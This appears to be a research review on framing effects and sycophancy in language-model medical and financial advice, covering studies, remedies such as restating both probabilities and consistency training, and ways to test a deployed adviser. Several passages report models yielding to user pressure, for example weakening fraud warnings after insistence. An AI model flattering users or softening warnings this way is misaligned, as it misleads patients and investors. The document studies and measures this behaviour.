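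The investor's slant affected models' answers much less when the investment was a fraud. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, ran 3,360 conversations with seven models about investments that ranged from index funds to fraudulent schemes. On a scale from 0 to 5, warnings about the frauds averaged 4.64 when the investor sounded enthusiastic and 4.57 when they asked neutrally. None of the models endorsed a fraud in its first answer, whereas members of the public acting as advisers did so 13% to 14% of the time.

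Continued pressure had more effect on some models. After the investor's second message, GPT-4o mini's warnings about frauds weakened by 2.33 points, while those from Claude and Gemini became slightly stronger. These results may not apply to ordinary shares, because an impossible return is easy to recognize whatever the investor says. The evidence on ordinary shares is less clear. In Hu and Zhao's experiment, nearly all the models agreed with the analyst more often when the report included the analyst's rating.

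### Preferences that should change the advice

A model that ignored everything users say about themselves could avoid sycophancy, but would be a poor adviser. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) measured how much medical advice changes in response to the values patients state. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each read a cancer case and a heart case, with either no stated preference or one of twelve statements, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". The models rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was on a scale from 1 to 5.

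All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.5 points (Gemini) to 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1), or 13% to 27% of the largest possible change. (Basu's text also gives this range as 3% to 7%, which doesn't match the study's own index.) For preferences expected to move the ratings in a particular direction, DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved that way, Claude's and GPT-5.2's did so 75% of the time, and Gemini's did so 62.5% of the time.

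Basu concludes that the models mention patients' values without giving them proportionate weight. That may be true, but nobody established how far the ratings should have moved. Without a stated preference, Claude and Gemini gave an average rating of 2, so a preference for gentler care could lower it by only one point, a quarter of the scale. The heart patient had chest discomfort, which may call for the same tests whatever the patient prefers. The study used only two cases and one answer per prompt, so it is best treated as a pilot. Gemini's result is still concerning because in more than a third of comparisons its advice did not move in the direction the patient's values implied.

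Financial advice responds much more strongly to what clients say. Some of this is clearly appropriate. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that a model recommended a saving rate about 10 percentage points lower when users mentioned financial hardship, as economic theory would suggest. Stated attitudes to risk have larger effects. In the study by Bakshi and colleagues, changing the answer to one question about risk greatly altered the recommended share of stocks. They also cite research in which a model was about three times as sensitive to this answer as human advisers were.

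Clients are entitled to say how much risk they will accept, so the advice should move. The difficulty is that many people in that study gave a different answer the second time. Bakshi and colleagues estimated how much weight a changed answer deserves from its reliability ρ, which is the correlation between people's first and second answers, and *R*², the share of the variation in answers that a client's age, wealth and other facts predict:

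λ = (ρ − *R*²) / (1 − *R*²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33.

By this standard, when a client's answer moves by one level, an adviser should revise the estimate of the client's attitude by a third of a level. The models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as this justifies. The comparison assumes that differences between the two answers are noise, but clients answered in 2007 and 2009, and the financial crisis between those dates must have changed some people's attitudes. If the true reliability were 0.8, the advice of six of the models would still move 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as justified, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's would move by about the right amount.

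Telling the models that the answer was unreliable made most of them steadier, but it also raised the recommended share of stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused to take any risk. Some of those clients may have ticked the wrong box, but for the rest, the models were overriding a clear preference.

Asking the client about a changed answer worked better. In a scripted test with 200 household profiles, the client gave an answer one level away from their previous one. When the model responded at once, its advice moved by 33.5 points on average. When it first asked about the difference and the client said the new answer was a mistake, the advice moved by only 1.9 points. If the client said the change was deliberate, the advice moved at least as far as it did without the question. The scripted clients always knew which answer they meant, but real clients may be less sure.

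## Does the wording of a model's answer change what people decide?

When a question describes a treatment as having "a 40% chance that it will not work", a model's answer can repeat that wording or describe the same risk as a 60% chance that it will work. In FrameBench-HPS, raters judged that answers to loss-worded questions made the action sound about a quarter of a point riskier on a five-point scale. But the raters scored only the text, so the test doesn't show whether a reader would have refused the treatment or kept the $8,000.

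Research on people gives good reason to expect an effect. In the Geneva survey, doctors and patients rated a new drug more favorably when they read death rates than when they read the equivalent survival rates, and a chatbot could present the same figures. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) put classic framing problems to 1,648 people through a chatbot, and the framing effect persisted, but the chatbot only presented the choices. Most experiments in which a model writes its own advice or summary measure something broader than framing.

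### Exam questions before and after a model's analysis

Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, studied 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. The participants answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read a model's analysis of each, and could then change their answers. They made 939 decisions, and their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%.

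The table shows how often each model answered correctly and how often participants changed their answers after reading its analysis. The last two columns are percentages of all decisions made with that model. The two Tülu models are versions of Llama 3.1 8B that were trained further in different ways.

| Model | Model's accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.4% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
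| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 25.6% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.1% | 22.2% | 3.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 20.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 14.7% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B (DPO) | 50.6% | 10.1% | 3.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B (SFT) | 50.0% | 15.1% | 6.6% |

Averaged across the eight models, 2.8% of decisions changed from right to wrong and about 17% from wrong to right. The changes from right to wrong total roughly 25 to 30 decisions in the whole experiment, too few to rank the models by how much harm they do.

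Some of this harm occurs because a model's wrong answer can lead a reader to abandon a right one. Among participants who started with the right answer, 10.3% abandoned it when the model was wrong. But 5.6% also abandoned it when the model was right. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this second group changed their answers because of how the models presented their information.

### What a rational reader would gain

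They use the term "rhetorical misalignment" for a model presenting information in a way that leads people to worse decisions than the information itself supports. To measure it, they compare an actual reader with a rational one who draws the correct conclusion from the same information. If *R*ᵣ is the average payoff of the rational reader's decisions and *R*ₐ that of the actual reader's, the loss is

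*R*ᵣ − *R*ₐ.

Suppose a physician is deciding whether to treat 100 patients. A treatment that works gains 10 points, one that fails loses 10, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. The physician knows only that the treatment works for half of such patients, so treating them all gains nothing on average.

A model can sort the patients into two groups of 50, one with a 70% chance of success and the other with a 30% chance. Treating someone in the first group gains 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points on average, and treating someone in the second group loses 4. A rational reader treats only the first group and gains 50 × 4 = 200 points, or 2 per patient across all 100.

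Suppose the model describes the first group as having "a 30% chance that it will not work", and this wording discourages the physician, who treats only 40 of the 50. The gain from the model's information then falls from 2 points per patient to 1.6, a loss of one fifth.

But a single gap like this doesn't show that the wording caused it. A physician who distrusts chatbots and ignores the analysis gains nothing and loses the full 2 points, whatever the wording. To isolate the framing effect, a researcher would need to give a second group of physicians the same information worded as "a 70% chance that it will work". If that group treated 48 of the 50 patients and gained 1.92 points per patient, the difference of 0.32 between the groups would be due to the wording.

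### Was the wording to blame?

In the experiment with the 162 participants, each person read an analysis as a model had written it, and nobody read a neutral version of it for comparison. Some people might also have changed a right answer simply because they had a second chance to think about a hard question.

The evidence that wording affects decisions therefore comes from participants' written explanations of why they changed their minds. Cheng and colleagues sorted these explanations by the bias they seemed to reflect. The most common was authority bias, or deferring to the model as an expert source, which appeared in 58.9% of the coded cases. People who defer in this way are reacting to the source more than to the wording. Deferring is also often sensible, since participants got fewer than half of the questions right by themselves and the five larger models got more than 80% right. Participants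 wrote their explanations after seeing the correct answers, so hindsight may have influenced them.

In one case, a question described a patient with earwax who could hear well. The model wrote that the earwax "may be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss", and a participant gave up the right answer because of this possible harm. The researchers link this case to loss aversion, but it isn't a framing effect, because the model's misleading sentence added a new claim about the patient.

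The paper's introductory example has the same problem. The paper describes "70% of patients improve" and "30% of patients experience adverse effects" as two wordings of identical data. They are not equivalent, because improving and having side effects are different events, and a physician who learns about side effects has a good reason to hesitate.

Cheng and colleagues used a simulation to try to isolate the effect of wording. They turned analyses by Gemini 2.5 Pro into a pool of neutral factual statements and had each model present the same statements in its own words. DeepSeek-V3.1 then played two readers, one told to reason by Bayes' rule and the other to show common biases, including framing effects. The two readers' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point when they read texts from the five larger models. With texts from the three small models, the biased reader was about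 3 to 6 points less accurate than the Bayesian one.

This suggests that the larger models' wording does little harm, but it is only weak evidence that the small models' wording does harm. The "rational" reader was right 92.3% of the time with GPT-5.1's text and only 75% to 80% of the time with the small models' texts. If all the texts had conveyed the same information, a rational reader should have done equally well with each. The small models probably left out or garbled some facts, and a reader instructed to be biased may cope less well with a muddled text. The simulation also doesn't show how a real physician would react.

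### Summaries that change the tone of their source

People also encounter a model's wording when they ask it to summarize something. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a summary differs in tone from its source, using 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted a framing change whenever the two labels differed.

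| Model | Reviews | News interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

The average is 26.4%. An earlier version of the paper, covering only four of these models, reported an average of 21.9%. All six models are small or old by current standards, and neither kind of text is medical or financial advice.

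Labelling errors may account for part of these rates. Alessa and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's labels against the star ratings of 500 reviews and found that 92% were correct. If it mislabels 8% of sources and, independently, 8% of summaries, at least one label is wrong in 1 − 0.92² ≈ 15% of pairs, which is about the same as the total rate for three of the models on reviews. A review that is hard to label probably has a summary that is hard to label too, so the errors may often cancel out, but they could still make up much of the lowest rates in the table.

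A change of label also isn't always a fault in the summary. In one example, a customer likes a tablet's apps and appearance, complains about its storage and battery, and decides to return it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5-turbo's summary of it negative. The negative summary may be the better guide, since the customer was returning the tablet. One peer reviewer of the paper objected that a single label oversimplifies the many texts that mix praise and criticism.

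To test whether such changes affect people, the researchers had 70 participants read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or model-written summaries, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the reviews. The university and the paper describe the first group as "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, so that group was about 1.6 times as likely to say they would buy.

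This is direct evidence that a model's summary can change what people intend to do. It is only weak evidence of how often that happens, because the researchers chose summaries with extreme changes in tone, such as from negative to positive. In the four models with published details, only 1.4% to 2.2% of review summaries changed from negative to positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less willing to buy. But *Soft Deception by Design* found that AI summaries of hotel reviews sounded more positive on average than the reviews, especially for poorly rated hotels.

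The medical equivalent would be a model that summarizes a leaflet for a patient. If the leaflet gives a 10% death rate and the summary gives a 90% survival rate, the model has changed the frame but not the risk. If the summary leaves out the risk of death, the model has withheld information. The label method can't distinguish these two cases, and the purchase experiment combined them.

### Advice that makes people less biased

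A model's answer can also correct a bias. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes a trial by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a behavioral research organization, with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. Participants faced four scenarios, each testing a different bias. One group had no help, one could consult Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one had to consult it before answering. The last group had to consult a version that encouraged reflection and didn't give answers.

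In the scenario on sunk costs (money already spent that can't be recovered), a club had booked a hotel room for a meeting and was then offered a better room for free. Among people who decided without help, the share who stayed with the hotel was 29 percentage points higher when the club had already paid $300 than when it had paid $30. Among people who had to consult the model, the difference was 16 points.

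In another scenario, participants imagined driving a passenger to the airport by a route that makes 11% of drivers late, when the alternative makes 15% late. If the passenger missed the flight, the share of participants choosing the worse route for the next trip rose by 32 points without help, but by only 10 with the model. The model also reduced anchoring. When a random number in the question rose from 100 to 50,000, people's median estimate of daily births in the United States rose by about 24,000 without help and by 2,000 with it.

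Consulting the model made the fourth bias, the decoy effect, worse. Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included the print edition. Half of them also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription at the same price as the expensive one. The decoy had no significant effect on people without help, but it did affect people who had to consult the model, because it changed the model's advice and they followed it. In the researchers' own tests, the model tended to recommend the cheap subscription when there was no decoy. When there was one, the model correctly identified the trick but still recommended the expensive subscription.

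These results may be too favorable to the model. Only 70% of the group that had to consult it finished the survey, compared with 94% of those without help, and impatient people may have dropped out. The groups also no longer differed significantly when BIT took the model away and gave people new scenarios on sunk costs and decoys.

None of the four scenarios varied gain and loss wording, and success on them may not carry over to problems that do. In the hotel and airport scenarios, one option is plainly better, so a model can remove the bias by pointing out that option. The disease problem has no better option, so a model would instead have to notice that the two wordings are equivalent and tell the user.

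### How far investors follow a model

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people act on a model's financial advice. In the study, 400 South Korean employees divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. They then saw one of two portfolios written by OpenAI models in 2024, either an aggressive one from GPT-4 Turbo or a more cautious one from GPT-4o, and could revise their choices.

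The researchers scored every final pension portfolio on a scale where 0 was the cautious recommendation and 1 was the aggressive one. People who had seen the aggressive recommendation scored 0.37 higher on average than people who had seen the cautious one, so their portfolios differed by about 37% as much as the advice did. Of all participants, 81% revised their portfolios, and those who did moved about halfway to the recommendation. The advice changed how much risk participants took but had no detectable effect on their return relative to that risk.

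If wording led a model to recommend 45% in stocks to one client and 60% to another, then at the same rate their actual holdings would differ by 5 to 6 percentage points. Someone who asks a chatbot before forming any plan might follow its advice more closely than the Korean participants did, because they had already chosen a portfolio.

Half of the participants also read a short paragraph explaining the recommended portfolio, but it made no detectable difference to how closely they followed the advice. The numbers in a recommendation may therefore matter more than the prose around them. However, the study compared an explanation with no explanation, not two differently worded explanations. A paragraph about how much of the pension the portfolio might lose could have a different effect from one about how much it would probably keep.

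Choi and colleagues also cite a 2026 field experiment in which customers of a savings bank received AI-based advice before a series of investment decisions. The advice came from a system built for the task, so the results may not apply to general chatbots.

### When advice widens or narrows the framing gap

So far, the evidence on biases in general suggests that models help more than they harm. Three of the four biases in the BIT trial shrank when people had to consult a model, and in the medical exam experiment, answers changed from wrong to right about six times as often as from right to wrong. None of these experiments shows whether a model's advice amplifies or reduces the effect of gain and loss wording.

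A simple calculation gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose that a person reads about a risk in one frame and copies it into a chatbot in the same frame. Let *h* be the framing gap in people's own choices, *m* the gap in the model's recommendations, and *w* the share of people who adopt the recommendation while the rest keep their own choice. The gap after advice is

(1 − *w*) × *h* + *w* × *m*.

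A model's advice narrows the gap if the model is less sensitive to wording than its users, and widens it if the model is more sensitive. People show a gap of about 22 points on problems like the disease problem. In the reserve fund study, GPT-4.1's gap was 62 points when it read only the scenario and 4 points when it could read up to four cards of further information. If 37% of people followed its advice (the Korean figure, used here as an illustration), their gap would grow to about 37 points in the first case and shrink to about 15 in the second. The same model could therefore widen or narrow the gap, depending on how much the user told it.

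The calculation leaves out the wording of the answer, which could add to the effect even when the recommendation stays the same. A trial could measure this by keeping the recommendation fixed and changing one sentence. All patients would read that a model advises surgery, but some would read that 90% of patients survive it and others that 10% die. The researchers would record how many in each group accept. Investors could read the same recommendation with either a fund's chance of a gain or its chance of no gain. No trial of this kind appears to exist for patients, clinicians or private investors.

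## What makes a model's advice less dependent on wording?

One remedy, probability canonicalization, changes the request before the model reads it. A program finds the probability in the user's message, calculates the chance of the opposite outcome and states both in one fixed sentence. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* tested this method directly on requests for advice. Developers can also instruct a model to disregard the wording, make it consider the opposite wording, or train it to answer consistently, but most of the evidence for these methods comes from tests of other kinds of wording.

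### Stating both probabilities

Here is the rewriting applied to one medical and one financial request:

| What the user writes | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| "There is a 40% chance that the treatment will not help." | "The probability that the treatment will help is 60%; the probability that it will not help is 40%." |
| "There is a 60% chance that the investment will make money." | "The probability that the investment will make money is 60%; the probability that it will not make money is 40%." |

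The rest of the message stays as it was. A patient who had written "a 60% chance that the treatment will help" would have the same sentence as the first patient.

Zhang and colleagues tested putting both probabilities in the request, using the 32 conversational scenarios from their repeat test with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran each scenario three times at each of four probabilities on every model, which gave 1,152 pairs of gain and loss answers. The recommendation changed category in 34.2% of pairs with the ordinary wording and in 6.7% (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 8.5%) with both probabilities in the request. The average difference in risk scores between the two frames fell from 0.36 points to almost exactly zero.

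The 6.7% disagreement is close to the 7.1% same-frame disagreement that the researchers had measured on the same scenarios. This is expected, because the program rewrites the gain request and the loss request into the same text, so any remaining disagreement is the kind that appears when a model answers one prompt twice. The remedy is still useful, because two patients with the same risk now get the same advice, apart from chance variation. But the experiment doesn't show that the models became less sensitive to framing.

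The fixed sentence may also change the advice patients get, because it puts the good outcome first and that order could make a model more likely to answer "yes." A program that always put the bad outcome first might produce more "no" answers, equally consistent. A researcher could test this by giving a model both orders and comparing its answers. If they still differed in only about 7% of pairs, seeing both probabilities would be enough to remove the effect. If they differed much more often, the benefit would have come from making the prompts identical.

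The rewriting was also easier than it would be in practice. The researchers knew the probability and the outcome in every scenario, so they could fill in a template. A deployed system has to find them in the user's message, and a mistake there can do more damage than the framing effect. If the program dropped the "not" from "a 40% chance that the treatment will not help", the model would receive a 40% chance that the treatment helps instead of 60%. Yoon and colleagues found that language models often misread negations, so a system that uses one for the rewriting should check the result against the original message.

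### Risks that don't fit the sentence

Many real messages contain no probability to rewrite. A patient may write that a complication is "rare", and NICE, the body that issues clinical guidelines in England, warns that people understand that word differently. A program that turned "rare" into "1%" would be inventing a fact, so it has to ask for the figure or find it in a reliable source. It would also need the baseline risk to rewrite a relative risk, such as "the new drug cuts deaths by a third", in absolute terms.

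When there are more than two outcomes, the sentence can be correct but leave out too much. Suppose 60 of 100 patients improve on one treatment, 30 stay the same and 10 get worse, while on another 60 improve and 40 get worse. Both treatments would be described as "60% will improve; 40% will not". A fair rewrite would list all the outcomes, with figures that add up to 100. It would need more figures if there were several time points. For the lung cancer case, the program would need the numbers alive and dead at three points for each of two treatments, and a note that the death counts are cumulative.

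The user may also have misunderstood the number. *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, a 2021 review by Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient that the antidepressant fluoxetine carries a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem. The patient may think she will have problems in 30% of her own sexual encounters, but the figure refers to the share of patients affected. If she tells a chatbot that she will have problems "30% of the time", the program will add that she will have none 70% of the time, and the model will receive a complete and balanced statement of the wrong risk.

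Rewriting the probability also doesn't change the rest of the message, which can still sway the model. For example, a patient might add that she is terrified of the operation, or an investor might say that her brother thinks the investment is a sure thing.

### Telling the model to ignore the wording

An instruction is easier to add than a rewriting step, and it doesn't depend on finding a number. Zhang and colleagues tested an instruction they call frame-robust prompting on the same scenarios. They told the model to identify both probabilities before giving advice, to rely on them and the facts of the scenario instead of the positive or negative phrasing, and to say if necessary information was missing.

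With the instruction, the rate of category changes fell from 34.2% to 22.8%. If chance variation stayed at about 7%, the instruction removed roughly two fifths of the wording's effect. Unlike the rewriting test, this test measures the models' sensitivity, because the two prompts still differed. Direct reversals rose from 6 to 18 of the 1,152 pairs, though the researchers don't regard this as a reliable increase.

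A vaguer warning helped even less in medicine. Wang and Redelmeier asked an OpenAI model to "keep in mind cognitive biases and other pitfalls of reasoning" in their ten clinical cases. Its answers became 50% longer and discussed cognitive biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%. A doctor reading one of these answers could easily think the model had corrected for bias.

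Telling models not to be sycophantic can also backfire. *SWAY* (2026) measured how far models go along with what a user's question takes for granted. With this instruction, Llama agreed with users more, while Claude Haiku and Claude Opus overcorrected and disagreed with users more than they did without it. Making the models reason through the opposite case worked much better, usually bringing measured sycophancy close to zero. *SWAY* acknowledges that a model ignoring everything users wrote would also score near zero.

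It may also help to give a model more facts, as the information cards did in the reserve fund test, or to choose a reasoning model, but neither has helped reliably.

### Making the model consider the opposite wording

In the procedure described in *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026), the model first answers the question as the user put it. It then rewrites the question with the opposite framing, uses both versions to write a short guideline for answering fairly and consistently, and revises its first answer to follow the guideline.

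The evidence for DeFrame concerns social stereotypes rather than risk. On BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about groups of people, bias across eight open models was about twice as high when a question had a negative tone as when it did not. DeFrame reduced this difference by 92% on average, and the bias itself by 93%.

Those figures probably overstate what the method would do for medical or financial advice. Lim and colleagues used the BBQ questions that lack the information needed to answer them, so the correct choice is always "Unknown". A procedure that makes a model more cautious will push it toward "Unknown" under both framings and shrink the difference between them. A model giving financial advice could be just as consistent by answering "uncertain" to every client. On a second benchmark, which counts harmful answers to open-ended questions, the full procedure reduced Llama 3.1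 8B's difference between framings only from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points.

Some of the pairs would also fail the equivalence test for framing. One pair in the paper is "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men". These are related stereotypes, but being rational and being emotional are different traits, so a model can treat the two statements differently without being inconsistent. That is not true of "a 60% chance that it will help" and "a 40% chance that it will not", which describe the same odds.

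The procedure could still be adapted to risk. A model asked about a 40% chance of failure would restate it as a 60% chance of success, compare its answers to the two versions and settle on one. This might help with messages that don't fit a fixed sentence. However, it takes four model calls per question instead of one. Lim and colleagues also mainly tested models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and nobody appears to have tried the procedure on survival rates or investment odds.

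### Training for consistent answers

Unlike the remedies so far, which a developer has to apply to every request, consistency training changes the model itself. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used it to make a model less likely to adopt a wrong answer that a user suggests. They recorded the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, added a remark such as "I like answer A" to the question, and trained the model to give its original answer to the version with the remark.

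The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion and how accurate it was on the same test without suggestions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Avoids suggestion: before | Avoids suggestion: after | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 66.0 |
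| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 89.1 |

Every model improved, and accuracy hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested with its reasoning step off, gained the least, but it had less room to improve. Training each model on its own answers mattered. When the researchers instead trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers written by the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

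This is harder to apply to gain and loss wording because a risk has no neutral version. Removing a user's opinion from a question makes it neutral, but "60% will improve" and "40% will not" are both frames. If a developer trained a model to answer loss-worded questions as it answers gain-worded ones, the model would become consistent by giving the more favorable advice for both wordings. The sentence with both probabilities would be a better source of training answers, provided that the order of the probabilities doesn't bias them.

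Consistency training can also teach a model to ignore correct suggestions along with wrong ones. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four versions of the training on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took questions that a model got wrong by itself and added a suggestion of either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less often, and the drop was about as large for correct suggestions as for wrong ones.

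This is not much of a drawback when a message contains only a frame, since the aim is to ignore the frame. But a patient's message may also contain a correct suspicion about the diagnosis and a preference for gentler treatment, and a model should ignore only the frame. Gupta and colleagues didn't test patients' preferences, so it is unclear whether those would lose influence too.

The benefit also depended on where the suggestion appeared. In training, it always came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the wrong answers it caused, and one made Llama slightly worse. Users put their fears and figures anywhere in a message, so training examples need to vary where these appear.

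*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that doesn't need a neutral version of the question. A model answers between 4 and 15 versions of a question, and training pushes its answers to all of them toward the majority answer. Across 11 sets of language tasks, agreement between versions rose by 11.6% on average, and the usual measure of accuracy improved on nine of them.

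Voting works less well with two frames. The method skips any question without a strict majority, so if the gain version produces "yes" and the loss version "uncertain", the model learns nothing from a case that needs correcting. Adding paraphrases would create a majority, but with five gain-worded versions and four loss-worded ones, the gain answer would win only because more versions used that wording. In the language tasks, the majority answer was usually right, but a question about a treatment or a startup that depends on the user's values may have no right answer.

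### What the user should see

All these methods aim to make the model's recommendation more consistent. The figures in the answer can still sway the reader, as the Geneva survey of doctors and patients showed, so they need to be balanced too. Research on leaflets and decision aids, which help patients compare treatments, offers guidance on how to do this. Bonner and colleagues cite a review of 105 studies with 31,043 people in which decision aids improved patients' knowledge. None of the studies discussed here has tested whether the same practices help when a language model writes the text.

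Showing both outcomes is the most direct counterpart to canonicalization. NICE suggests combining numbers with pictures so that people see the positive and negative framing at once. The Patient Information Forum (PIF) gives the example of a side effect that 3 of 100 people had and 97 did not. In a study by Peng and colleagues, medical students who saw both sets of figures gave intermediate advice.

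Whole-number frequencies are more contested. NICE recommends "10 in 100" over "10%", whereas Bonner and colleagues accept either for a single risk and find that percentages work better for comparing several. They also report that people, especially those less comfortable with numbers, tend to see a frequency as a higher risk than the equivalent percentage. The choice of format is therefore a kind of framing, and a model that gave benefits as percentages and harms as frequencies could bias a decision without misstating anything. Both sources recommend using one format throughout. PIF adds that the denominators should match, so that readers compare 1 in 100 with 2 in 100 rather than with 1 in 50.

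There is less disagreement about absolute risks. NICE advises doctors to say that a risk rises from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, not that it doubles. An answer about the treatment for a chronic condition could say that of 100 patients who take it, 60 improve within a year and 40 do not, while of 100 who don't take it, 45 improve and 55 do not. (The period and the figures for untreated patients are invented.) It should then state that 15 more people in 100 improve because of the treatment. Without the figures for untreated patients, a reader might credit the treatment with all 60 improvements.

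These recommendations were written for health, and the one about restating percentages as counts works poorly in finance. "60 of 100 patients" refers to a count, but a 60% chance that a friend's startup will succeed is usually somebody's guess. Rewriting it as "60 of 100 startups like this one" would make the guess look like a statistic. The answer should include the source of the number and the amount of money at stake.

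The last practice is to ask what matters to the person. *Shared decision-making*, Carmona's summary of the NICE guidance, advises discussing risks and benefits in the context of the person's life and values. For the treatment, a model could ask whether a chance of improving that is 15 percentage points higher is worth a year of side effects. For the startup, it could ask what the user would do if they lost the $8,000. The closest test with a model is a scripted conversation by Bakshi and colleagues. Asking the client about a changed answer kept the advice steady when the client had made a mistake, but the question was about the client's attitude to risk, not the wording of a probability.

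In the systematic review *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues conclude that gain and loss framing affects how people perceive a risk and feel about it. They found far stronger evidence that the presentation of numbers changes perceptions than that it changes health behavior or intentions. Balanced figures also come too late if the user's wording has already shifted the recommendation. If the phrase "a 40% chance that it will not help" leads a model to answer "no", displaying both probabilities afterward doesn't correct that advice, so the request also needs to include both probabilities before the model answers it.

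## How should a deployed adviser be tested?

A hospital that puts both probabilities into every request still has to test whether this works in its own product. Published results can't show this, because they come from other models and prompts, and mostly from invented questions. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* recommends testing the exact model and prompt an organization plans to use, with each question worded in more than one way. A hospital or financial firm can do this by combining methods from several published studies.

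### Writing the questions

The best starting point is a random sample of requests that people have sent to the product, with identifying details removed. Before launch, a hospital could use questions people have asked its nurses, and a financial firm could use questions people have asked its advisers. *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for LLM Evaluation* (2026), a guide from engineers at the job site Indeed, explains that the usual statistics assume a random sample of the questions the system will face. Choosing memorable cases instead breaks that assumption.

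Irrelevant details are likely to matter most in close decisions, which may be rare in a random sample of cases. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) added remarks such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" to medical cases. When doctors considered two levels of urgency acceptable, these remarks raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. In clear-cut cases, they had no significant effect on how often the tool underestimated the urgency. A tester should therefore include enough close decisions to report their results separately.

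The next step is to write each request in both frames. Suppose a patient wrote, "The surgeon says 4 in 100 people have a stroke after this operation. Should I have it?" In the matching version, the surgeon says 96 in 100 people do not have a stroke after it. Everything else in the message stays the same, including any fears the patient mentions. Requests without a usable figure, such as those in which the patient calls a complication "rare", need a separate test.

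A program can check that the two figures add up to 100%, but experts have to check that the two versions mean the same thing. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, two reviewers checked that both versions in each pair described the same decision and outcome, and that neither made the consequences sound more severe in some other way. The researchers rewrote any pair that failed and had it reviewed again.

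In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) told a language model to rewrite 60 medical cases in a patient's voice without adding or removing facts. A physician who hadn't seen the tested models' answers found that eight rewrites had changed the content or the apparent urgency, and the researchers replaced them. Without this kind of review, a tester could mistake a change in the facts for a framing effect.

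Each version also needs at least two paraphrases, because one model's gap in the reserve fund test varied by 50 points between paraphrases. Testing several probability levels is useful as well. FrameBench-HPS used 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, but many medical risks are much closer to zero, so a hospital should choose levels that suit the decision. Widely spaced levels, such as a 2% and a 20% risk of stroke, show whether the advice changes with the risk itself.

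Developers should use one set of questions to adjust the product when it fails and keep another for the final test. Otherwise, they may end up with a prompt that works only on the questions they used. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* used 8 conversational scenarios for development checks and 32 others for its results.

### Running the actual product

The tester should use the same product that patients or clients will use, with its system prompt, documents, safety filters and usual settings. If the product rewrites probabilities, the tester should enter the original message so that the test also catches rewriting mistakes. The tester should ask each question in a new conversation, with any memory of earlier ones switched off, so that the model never receives both versions of a question together.

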